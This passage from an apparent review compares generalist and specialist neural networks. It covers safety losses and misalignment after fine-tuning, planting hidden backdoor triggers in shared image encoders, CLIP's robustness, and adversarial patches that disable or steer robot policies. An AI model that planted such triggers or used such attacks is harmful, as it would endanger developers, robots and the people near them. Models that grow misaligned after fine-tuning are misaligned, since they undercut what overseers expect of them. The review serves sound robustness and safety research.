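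Data written by people can have a similar effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most downvotes produced the most misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones produced some. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless human-written data. Some of this may be general disruption from unfamiliar data rather than an effect specific to safety.

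Losses are sometimes larger when developers extend a language model to images. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the three unified models built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost between 9 and 47 points on harmful text requests, though the further training, rather than the images, may have caused the drop. A text-only model without this training would have kept its original rate.

The type of data affects which safety behaviour suffers. Fine-tuning on insecure code barely changed GPT-4o's refusals but made its answers to innocent questions much worse, whereas extending Qwen to images weakened its refusals. Testing only one of these behaviours after fine-tuning could give false reassurance about the other.

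### Hidden triggers in a shared encoder

An attacker who can influence training may plant a fault that stays inactive until a chosen signal appears. With a shared image encoder, the signal could be a small pattern in the corner of an image. The attacker trains the encoder to produce normal features for ordinary images, but the features of some other object whenever the pattern is present. Developers who later train task heads on that encoder may inherit the fault even if their own data are clean.

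Testing accuracy on ordinary images won't detect the fault, because those images don't contain the pattern. Further training on clean data may not remove it. In the two-weight example, training on B changed only the weights that B's input used. Similarly, clean images may hardly use the features that respond to the trigger, so training on them may leave those features mostly unchanged. Fine-tuning the entire encoder is more likely to disrupt its response to the trigger than training only a new head, but doesn't guarantee removing it.

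The trigger need not affect every task. If it makes a stop sign's features resemble those of a speed-limit sign, a head that reads road signs will probably fail, while a head that estimates depth may still work because the two signs have similar shapes. A network trained on one task can also contain a hidden trigger, but the harm is limited to that task unless other developers reuse its encoder.

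## Whether breadth helps when test data differ from training data

A generalist might handle distribution shift better than a specialist because it has learned from a wider range of examples. Most of the evidence comes from networks that classify photographs, especially CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions.

### Effective robustness

A model that does well on ordinary photographs usually does well on unusual ones too, so a high score on the unusual ones may only reflect its general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two. They tested many standard models on an ordinary test set and on a shifted one, then fitted a curve, β, that predicts the shifted score from the ordinary one. The effective robustness of a model f is

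ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set. A model on the curve has a ρ of 0.

The curve is a straight line if both accuracies are expressed as the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. As an invented example, suppose a shift halves those odds for every standard model. A standard model with 75% accuracy on ordinary photographs has odds of 3 to 1. The curve predicts odds of 1.5 to 1 on the shifted ones, which is 60%. Here are two invented models measured against that curve:

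| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | ρ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 64% | 60% | +4 |
| B | 90% | 80% | 81.8% | −1.8 |

Model A has more effective robustness, but model B is more accurate on both sets and would be the better one to use.

A training technique can raise ρ while lowering a model's accuracy on shifted data. If model A were a modified version of a standard model that scored 80% and 66.7%, the technique would have raised ρ from 0 to 4 but lowered accuracy on the shifted photographs by 2.7 points. Taori and colleagues call the change in accuracy on shifted data "relative robustness" and argue that a useful technique should improve both measures.

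### What worked for ordinary classifiers

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on many shifted versions of it. Of these models, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training. Some of the shifts were synthetic, made by altering existing images with noise, blur or an adversarial attack. Others were natural and used new, unaltered images, such as those in ImageNetV2, a test set that researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

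Most of the techniques gave little or no effective robustness to natural shifts. Resistance to synthetic changes was also at best weakly related to effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Adversarial training made models more consistent across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video test. But its average relative robustness there was −8.5 points, which means the adversarially trained models were less accurate on that test than ordinary models.

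The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data. One network trained on a billion Instagram images had a ρ of 1.5 points, but another trained on 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23, so a larger dataset alone was not enough. The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Extra data raised ρ there by up to 29.1 points, and one combination of altered training images raised it by 11.2 points without extra data.

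Taori and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as 1/32 of the images. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left the models on the same curve. Reducing the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 or 125 didn't change effective robustness either. More data of the same kind made the models more accurate without increasing their effective robustness. These experiments could only shrink ImageNet, and enlarging a dataset might have a different effect.

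### Whether captions made CLIP robust

CLIP appeared to be an exception to this pattern. It can classify photographs without training on the specific classes, which researchers call zero-shot classification. It compares the features of an image with those of short captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data by up to 75%. CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models.

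Unlike earlier classifiers, CLIP learned from 400 million images, from captions instead of class labels, and with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of matching images and captions together and pushes others apart. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

To isolate the effect of captions, one study found the original Flickr text for 463,622 labeled ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the captions and another on the labels. On most shifts, the two networks showed the same relationship between accuracy on standard test data and accuracy on shifted data, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting the caption-trained network from CLIP's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

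The researchers then did the reverse, removing most of the language from a set of about 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP's training method produces robustness. They first trained a network to learn features from the images alone. They then trained it to classify using 1.7 million of the photographs, which they had labelled by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A network trained with CLIP's method on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two networks had similar effective robustness.

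Fang and colleagues also tried over a hundred combinations of test captions and several contrastive methods on ImageNet, but none explained CLIP's advantage. They concluded that its robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training images. Captions help indirectly by letting developers train on varied web images without labelling each one by hand.

In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) found a larger role for the training method. They compared CLIP-style models with ordinary classifiers whose labels came from searching the same captions. The ordinary classifiers were sometimes more robust on two web collections, LAION and CC-12M, but always less robust on the Flickr collection. Changing only the rules for matching captions to classes altered robustness by up to 20%.

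Part of this effect may still come from the data. The search discards photographs whose captions contain no class name, so changing the matching rule changes the training set. Feuer and colleagues also mainly used average accuracy on shifted data and its ratio to ordinary accuracy. Neither measure fully removes the advantage of a generally better model, and they advise against using the ratio when ordinary accuracies differ widely. Their results show that the loss and the labelling method can matter, but do not support the idea that captions always make a network more robust.

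### Whether CLIP had already seen the test styles

If the data are responsible, varied images may have taught CLIP features that work in unfamiliar conditions, or the training data may have contained images much like the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images.

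Overlap between training and test images may explain some of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. About 3.1% of the sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those with no similar image there.

The researchers then removed every training image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was. After retraining without these 8.3 million images, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.21% to 44.78%. A standard model with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would score about 14%. Close matches to individual test images therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

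However, removing sketches of dogs that resemble a test image still leaves sketches of cats, cars and chairs in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) estimated that after images resembling those in six test sets were removed, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions, such as sketches. To remove the whole style, they labelled thousands of images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and kept 57 million images that were very likely to be photographs.

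They trained CLIP on this set and on other sets of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |

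Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, such as collages, which might have caused some of the difference. But the third set had no such images, and training on its 13 million renditions restored the lost accuracy. The ratio of the photograph-only model's accuracy to the random-sample model's was steady from 4 million to 57 million training images, though nobody has run the same test at the scale of the original CLIP.

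These findings fit together if CLIP can recognise a drawing of a dog by combining what it learns from photographs of dogs with what it learns from drawings of other things. It does much worse when it has never seen drawings. More photographs still helped a little, because a model trained on more of them needed fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy.

The model trained only on photographs kept CLIP's full effective robustness on photographic tests, which include unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a varied training set helps beyond exposure to artistic styles. But the researchers didn't remove unusual viewpoints or backgrounds from the training photographs, so familiarity with them could also explain this result.

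### What fine-tuning does to the gain

Developers often adapt a broad model to a narrower task, which can remove much of its advantage. Radford and colleagues trained a simple classifier for ImageNet on top of CLIP's features, without changing CLIP's weights. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. Accuracy dropped by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on a set of objects in unusual positions and 2.8 on sketches, but rose on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet.

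By this stage, almost all the effective robustness had gone, largely because the expected accuracy had risen rather than because the model performed worse. Under the invented curve above, a model that improves from 76.2% to 85.4% on ordinary photographs is expected to improve from about 62% to 75% on shifted ones. If its shifted accuracy stays the same, ρ falls by 13 points.

Another of their comparisons avoids this problem. A classifier trained on CLIP's features with 16 examples of each class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate under distribution shift. Since the two were equally accurate on ImageNet, the drop was a real loss of robustness. Both used the same features, so the loss must have come from how the new classifier used them. It may have relied on patterns that hold in ImageNet but not elsewhere, though Radford and colleagues did not establish the cause.

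Training all the weights can also change the features. Fang and colleagues cite Andreassen and colleagues, who found that effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. Other researchers have found ways of adapting CLIP that make it more robust on some tasks, so this loss is not inevitable. A developer would need to test the adapted model on data that differ from its training data, because the broad model's results no longer apply to it.

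### Shifts that pretraining did not cover

Zero-shot CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which was worse than a simple classifier trained directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. They acknowledge that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of generalizing to data unlike what it was trained on, and that its approach depends on the hope that "all data will be effectively in-distribution".

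A classifier built on CLIP's features can be fragile even after training on digits. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained such classifiers on clean MNIST digits and compared them with networks trained on the digits from scratch. The two kinds did equally well on clean images. But when the researchers added mild random noise, with a standard deviation of 8% of the brightness range, the CLIP-based classifier fell more than 40 points behind with ResNet-50, a common architecture.

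When Li and colleagues rotated the digits instead, the pretrained models were only slightly worse under mild and moderate rotations and much better under strong ones. They suggest that this kind of noise is rare in CLIP's training data while rotated objects are common. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding noisy images to the pretraining data. The comparison also gave the networks trained from scratch an advantage, because all their weights could adapt to digits, whereas the CLIP-based models could adapt only their final layer.

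Li and colleagues found that, on photographs of 15 kinds of bird, networks pretrained on ImageNet withstood noise and low resolution better than CLIP. The birds came from ImageNet, and the ImageNet networks had already learned to tell them apart, which weakens this result as evidence against broad training. The study also found that fitting the final layer on data that included mildly noisy images sometimes made pretrained models much more robust. Features from broad training can therefore contain the information needed to classify noisy images even if a classifier trained on clean images doesn't use it well.

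More recent vision-language models perform very differently on simple tests and specialised ones. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used five datasets with controllable shifts. For example, a training set might contain only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while the test set contained every shape in every colour. The study also used three real-world datasets: animals photographed by automatic cameras in new places, satellite images from other times and regions, and tumour images from different hospitals.

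The next table gives average accuracies in per cent. Some models were trained on each task's data. The others answered zero-shot, with the best of the prompts that Jeon and colleagues tried.

| Model | Trained on the task's data | Five controlled datasets | Three real-world datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | Yes | 60.13 | 52.58 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | Yes | 82.64 | 67.76 |
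| CLIP-large | No | 86.22 | 29.06 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 88.24 | 24.02 |
| GPT-4o | No | 82.57 | 45.16 |
| Average of seven zero-shot models | No | 82.31 | 32.18 |

GPT-4o scored 52% on the animals, 26% on the satellite images and 58% on the tumour images, where guessing would give about 50%. CLIP-large scored the same as guessing on the tumour images. A small specialist model trained on the relevant data was far more useful than any of these generalists, and it did better still if first trained on ImageNet.

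The low scores do not show that the generalists lack effective robustness. The zero-shot models never trained on images from the original hospitals, so testing them on a new hospital was not a shift from their training data in the same sense. They may have scored just as low on tumour images from the original hospitals, and measuring the effect of the shift would require those scores too. Jeon and colleagues published these results in January 2025, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models after GPT-4o, so the absolute scores may be a poor guide to how current systems perform.

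### Missing and conflicting modalities

A network that uses several modalities is exposed to some shifts that don't affect a single-modality specialist. A sensor may stop working, a sound recording may be too noisy to use, or a caption may describe a different picture. The effect depends on how much weight the network gives each modality.

A hypothetical network estimates the distance to the car ahead by adding 0.8 times a radar reading to 0.2 times a camera-based reading. If both readings are 50 metres, the estimate is 50 metres. If the camera fails and its reading becomes zero, the estimate falls to 40 metres. If the radar fails in the same way instead, the estimate falls to 10 metres. A specialist that uses only radar would be unaffected by the camera failure but would have no second source if the radar failed.

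Suppose instead that the radar reads 50 metres and the camera 20. The network outputs 44 metres, which matches neither reading, and doesn't signal a conflict. Two specialist networks would give separate estimates, and the system could raise an alarm when they differ, much as Chen and colleagues detected attacks by comparing two networks. A generalist could learn to do the same, or to rely on the radar alone when the camera fails, but it would need either training examples with missing or conflicting inputs or a separate check.

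A network may also ignore a modality it could have used. For example, a model might answer u·t + v·s, where t is the evidence in the text, s is the evidence in the image, and u and v are learned weights. In training, t and s both always equal the right answer. If the model starts as a language model that already uses the text perfectly, u = 1 and v = 0. Its error is zero, so the gradient for v is also zero and the model never learns to use the image. When the text later becomes uninformative (t = 0), the model answers 0, even if the image shows that the answer is 1.

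A model might answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana, even though the banana in the photograph is green. Ordinary test scores can hide this fault because most bananas are yellow. A tester can expose it by replacing the photograph with a blank or unrelated one. If accuracy hardly changes, either the model isn't using the image or the questions don't require it.

A model can also rely on written text over an object's appearance. A written label led CLIP to mistake an apple for an iPod, although that conflict was within a single image.

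Jeon and colleagues varied the wording of the question while keeping the images the same, so only the text shifted. On a dataset of simple shapes, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy ranged from 49% to 86% depending on the prompt, while GPT-4o scored 93% with all three prompts. Prompts written for a specific dataset didn't always help, and on clothing photographs one reduced the accuracy of another model, Phi-3.5-vision, from 82.5% to 53.75%. An ordinary image classifier can't fail this way because it takes no written question. The study did not test missing modalities, since it always supplied a complete image.

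### More tasks or more varied data

CLIP can do many classification tasks, but it learned them all through a single training task, matching images with captions. Its robustness is therefore evidence that varied data helps, not that learning many tasks does. The controlled experiments support the same conclusion. Fang and colleagues changed the training task on the same photographs and found little difference, while replacing photographs with renditions in the training data more than doubled CLIP's accuracy on renditions. Taori and colleagues found no benefit from adding classes drawn from the same source, though adding classes is not quite the same as adding tasks.

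Generalists may still benefit in practice, because a new task usually brings new data. For example, adding a depth task made Klingner and colleagues' segmentation network more resistant to noise, but the task came with unlabelled video, which could have caused some of the improvement. Resistance to artificial noise is also a poor predictor of resistance to natural shifts. In Gato's block-stacking test, training on hundreds of other tasks gave no clear advantage on unfamiliar shapes.

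The Taskonomy photographs would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train one network on depth alone and another on depth plus ten other tasks, using the same photographs and encoder, then compare their depth errors in kinds of building that neither had seen. They would need to repeat the test with different auxiliary tasks, because the effect of an added task under attack varied so much between pairs of tasks.

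## How generalist robot policies fail

A robot policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into movements. Most recent generalist policies are vision-language-action models. Developers make them by fine-tuning a vision-language model on recordings that pair a robot's camera images with an instruction and the movements that carried it out. The model takes an image and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs small changes in the position and angle of the robot's hand, along with a command to open or close the gripper. Google DeepMind's RT-2 established this design in 2023. Most of the tests below use OpenVLA or π0, two later models with public weights.

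### Why small errors build up

A captioning model that misreads one photograph can still read the next one correctly. A robot's mistake changes what it sees next. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write the process as a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, l), sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ).

At time t, the policy π picks an action aₜ based on the observation oₜ and the instruction l. The action moves the world from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ according to the transition function P, and the next observation comes from the new state. A bad action can leave the robot's hand somewhere it never went in the training recordings, where the policy is more likely to make another mistake.

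Suppose each action adds 1 mm of error to the position of a robot's hand. If earlier errors neither grow nor shrink, the hand is 50 mm off after 50 actions. If each action also enlarges the existing error by 5%, the hand is about 209 mm off. But if the policy corrects a fifth of the existing error each time, the hand is never more than 5 mm off. The loop can therefore correct errors or compound them, depending on whether the policy has learned to recover.

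A robot's errors can also injure someone or break something. Most experiments measure only how often the robot completes its task, so an arm that never moves and an arm that knocks over a glass both count as failures. The results therefore give little information about how dangerous the policies are.

### Changed scenes

Generalist robot policies are usually tested on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. Many models succeed in over 90% of attempts, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny differences in where the objects start.

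*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed these simulated scenes in seven ways and tested ten models. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the models and the average for all ten. "Noise" covers blur and similar image distortions, and "layout" covers added objects and moved targets. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Noise | Layout | Light | Wording | Background |
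|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| Average of ten | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 50.8 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 67.5 |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose reduced performance the most. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same general pattern across earlier benchmarks. Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were large, such as doubling the camera's distance from the scene, so the averages combine mild and severe shifts.

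Models differed partly because some had a second camera on the robot's wrist, and the camera test moved only the outside camera. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of attempts after the outside camera was moved, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both views blacked out, success rates fell almost to zero.

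Extra objects barely affected several of the models, but moving the target object did much more harm. In simulated tests by Zhou and colleagues, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object was more than 0.2 of the benchmark's distance units from its usual place. π0.5, a later version of π0, did not fail completely until about 0.4 units. In one test, when the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot's hand closed on the empty spot where it normally stood.

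Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials each, and consistently found that the two changes together did more harm than they would if they acted independently.

More varied training data can reduce some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional simulated recordings with changed scenes. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera, the rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same automated process generated the training and test scenes, so the policy had trained on changes much like those in the test, just as CLIP's training data had included sketches.

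A newer model does considerably better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall and 96.2% with a changed starting pose, which was one of the worst conditions a year earlier. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult.

Trials on physical robots are much smaller. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports a trial in which a robot had to put a shuttlecock on a plate. After ordinary fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts under familiar conditions and 9 of 10 with changed colours, but in none of 10 with the object in a new position. Two rounds of reinforcement learning raised success in the new position to 7 of 10. This is only one task, but the result fits the finding from simulation that position matters more than appearance.

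### Whether policies follow the instruction

Rewording the instruction was one of the least harmful changes in LIBERO-Plus, which could mean that the policies understand language well or that they hardly use it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the instruction from LIBERO's simulated tasks. It also tested policies on new instructions that were feasible in familiar scenes, counting how often the robot did the new task and how often it did the one it had learned there. All figures are percentages of attempts.

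| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction, all suites | No instruction, Goal suite | New instruction, did new task | New instruction, did old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

High success without an instruction is partly due to the benchmark, since a robot that has only ever done one task in a scene can guess what to do. In the Goal suite, every task uses the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do, and success collapsed without it. The policies had therefore learned to use instructions where training required it, but could neglect them where the image already predicted the right action.

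The new instructions give stronger evidence of a fault. Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so failure at those could have other causes. But a robot that carries out the old task instead is clearly not doing what it was told. In one suite, when Fang, Feng and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to handle, average success on the same new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

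Experiments have given conflicting results about when the instructions matter. When Fei and colleagues removed them, OpenVLA-OFT got significantly worse only on the Long suite, which contains tasks with several steps. When Fang, Feng and colleagues did the same, the same kind of model still succeeded in 85% of attempts on that suite and did badly on the Goal suite instead.

A policy can also respond to a word without connecting it to anything in the scene. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an example in which the red object was always at the bottom during training. The word "red" then made the robot move down, even when the red object was at the top.

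Fang, Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by running the policy twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerating the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

Setting the weight ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence than usual. When a separately trained vision-only policy supplied a_without, the action predicted without the instruction, π0.5's success on new instructions in simulation rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, though it still failed most of the new tasks. On physical robots, Fang, Feng and colleagues report an average improvement of 17.2% in task success.

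### Attacks with patches

Most recent attacks use a patch, a coloured square placed where the robot's camera can see it. The attacker may choose any colours but can cover only a small part of the image, so someone could print the patch and leave it on a table. The attacker optimises the patch on a model whose weights they have, then tries it on other models.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, built a patch that covered about 5% of the image, using a version of OpenVLA trained on the Long suite. In simulation, it cut OpenVLA's average success from 76.5% to 0.5%, whereas a patch of random noise reduced it only to 71.7%. The patch had little effect on π0, which has a different architecture and training data, and lowered its success from 92% to 86%. In a small physical trial with three tasks and three repeats, the robot failed every time the patch was present. (Other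 results that Lu and colleagues label "physical" come from simulated tests of a patch built on recordings of real robots.)

π0 turned out to be much less resistant to a different attack. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, placed a simulated patch 25 cm wide beneath an object that the robot had to handle. They optimised it on FastWAM, a world action model, which learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. They then used the same patch on four other policies, without further optimisation. The table gives average success in per cent.

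| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50 | 62.25 | 35.25 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 41.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 41.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 49.25 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 24.25 |

Some of the damage comes from putting any strange square under the object, since a random patch there accounts for about a quarter of π0's drop in success and over half of FastWAM's. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the earlier attack by Lu and colleagues on FastWAM and placed that patch under the object too, π0's success fell to 49%. π0's apparent resistance in the earlier test therefore depended heavily on how the attacker built and placed the patch.

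Liu and colleagues optimised the patch only on the Long suite, but it also reduced Cosmos Policy's success on the Object suite from 100% to 8%. An attacker could also use the patch to choose which part of a task would fail. When the researchers put it under the second of two objects to be moved, only 10 of 300 attempts succeeded. In 87% of the failures, the robot had already dealt with the first object correctly.

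These results show transfer between policies on one simulated benchmark, not between robots with different bodies. Liu and colleagues also report that printed versions of their patches disrupted a physical robot's tasks, but the main paper gives no success rates for those trials.

One possible reason an adversarial patch disrupts many tasks is that the network mistakes it for part of the robot. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports that a patch from an earlier attack produced strong robot-like features in the image encoder. Almost every task depends on locating the robot's hand, so an error about its position could make all of them fail. According to the same paper, a patch built on a public model can also work on versions that other developers have fine-tuned for tasks unknown to the attacker.

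Whether an attack transfers between models may depend on how similarly they arrange their features, as Gupta and colleagues argued for altered images. Lu and colleagues found that a linear map from their source model's image features explained about 65% of the variation in a target model's features.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack that tries to steer the robot towards a particular action whenever the attacker's patch is visible. Such control would be more dangerous than causing a failed grasp, because the attacker could choose a harmful movement.

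An attacker might also change the instruction. The tests with missing and replaced instructions suggest that this would have little effect where the scene already determines what the robot does, and a much larger effect in settings like the Goal suite. But those tests didn't search for the most damaging wording, so they can't show how well a deliberate attack through language would work.

### Generalists against specialists

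*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, provides the most careful comparison. The team trained a generalist on about 1,700 hours of robot recordings, including its own recordings of more than 500 tasks, and compared it with specialists trained from scratch on one task each. In the physical trials, the people running the robots didn't know which policy they were testing.

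The generalist was tested both before and after fine-tuning on each task. The table covers tasks already in the generalist's training data and shows how often the fine-tuned generalist was significantly better or worse than the specialist. Each policy made 50 physical or up to 200 simulated attempts per task and condition.

| Setting | Comparisons | Fine-tuned generalist better | Fine-tuned generalist worse |
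|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, normal conditions | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulation, changed conditions | 16 | 10 | 1 |
| Physical robot, normal conditions | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Physical robot, changed conditions | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Broad pretraining clearly helped in simulation, and its average advantage grew when conditions changed. General skill alone would not necessarily cause that growth, though some of the advantage may not count as effective robustness. The physical results also suggest that broad pretraining helps, but eight comparisons are too few to show whether it helps more when conditions change.

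The generalist performed much worse without fine-tuning. In simulation, it was about level with the specialists overall. On physical robots, it was significantly worse in three of the eight comparisons and better in none. The TRI team later found an error in how they had scaled the training data, which may have lowered the generalist's scores. Their statistics cover only the policies they trained, so another training run might give different results.

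These findings support broad pretraining followed by specialisation, which is different from using one network for everything. Fine-tuning can make a policy less general. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports that, in simulation, a policy pretrained on 117 tasks got better at a new task but worse at the old ones, and its general ability didn't carry over to variations of the new task. This needn't contradict the TRI results, because a fine-tuned generalist can lose some robustness and still be more robust than a policy trained from scratch.

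In simulated tests by Fei and colleagues, separate OpenVLA-OFT policies for each of LIBERO's four suites succeeded in 69.6% of LIBERO-Plus attempts, compared with 67.9% for one policy trained on all four. The single policy did better when the lighting changed but worse when the starting pose changed. All the policies started from the same broadly pretrained model, so the test shows only that combining the four suites brought no overall benefit.

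The choice matters more under attack. Lu and colleagues applied their patch to the same two kinds of policy in simulation. Each cell gives the success rate, in per cent, before and after the attack.

| Suite | One policy for all four suites | Separate policy for each suite |
|---|---|---|
| Long (used to build the patch) | 97 → 6 | 94 → 3 |
| Spatial | 99 → 7 | 98 → 66 |
| Object | 99 → 0 | 98 → 43 |
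| Goal | 98 → 10 | 98 → 62 |

The patch disabled the shared policy on every suite, but did much less damage to the specialists for the three suites the attacker hadn't used. On Long, the suite the attacker had used, the specialist was no safer than the shared policy. Six older patch attacks showed a similar pattern. All six reduced the shared policy's average success more than the specialists', but five hurt the specialist more on Long. An attacker might still disable all four specialists by building a separate patch for each suite, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

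## Whether repairing the shared part protects every task

If one patch can disable a shared robot policy on every suite of tasks, repairing the shared weights might protect them all. The main repair researchers have tried is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it. It works, but it makes the network less accurate on ordinary images, which may worsen performance on every task that uses the shared weights.

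### Adversarial training with a second task

Mao and colleagues tested whether a second task still helps when a network is adversarially trained. They adversarially trained single-task networks for segmentation and depth on Cityscapes, then did the same for networks with an extra task. The table shows segmentation scores in mIoU (higher is better) and depth errors (lower is better) at a budget of 4/255.

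| Training | Segmentation, clean | Segmentation, Houdini | Depth error, clean | Depth error, PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, ordinary | 48.58 | 5.04 | 1.80 | 10.80 |
| Specialist, adversarial | 41.95 | 17.05 | 2.24 | 2.85 |
| Segmentation and depth, adversarial | 43.27 | 19.45 | 2.07 | 2.61 |

The second task added 2.40 points to segmentation under attack and cut the depth error by 8.4%. Adversarial training did far more, adding 12 points to the segmentation specialist's score under the Houdini attack. However, it also lowered that specialist's score on clean images by 6.6 points, of which the second task recovered only 1.3.

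The gain of 2.40 is the largest of the three. Adding both tasks gained 2.11, and adding image reconstruction alone barely helped. The specialist also trained only on attacks against segmentation, while the multi-task networks trained on attacks against both the main and the extra task, so some of the benefit may come from the more varied attacks rather than from the extra task itself.

### Training against attacks on one task

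Mao and colleagues measured only the main task in each network. Zhang and colleagues measured all three tasks in their fully shared NYUv2 network, and tested whether training against attacks on one task protects the others. Each row of the next table represents a network trained on a different kind of altered image. The middle columns show the average percentage by which a PGD attack with a budget of 8 worsened the three tasks. The last column shows how much worse the network became on clean images.

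| Attack used in training | Segmentation attacked | Surface normals attacked | Depth attacked | Balanced attack | Cost on clean images |
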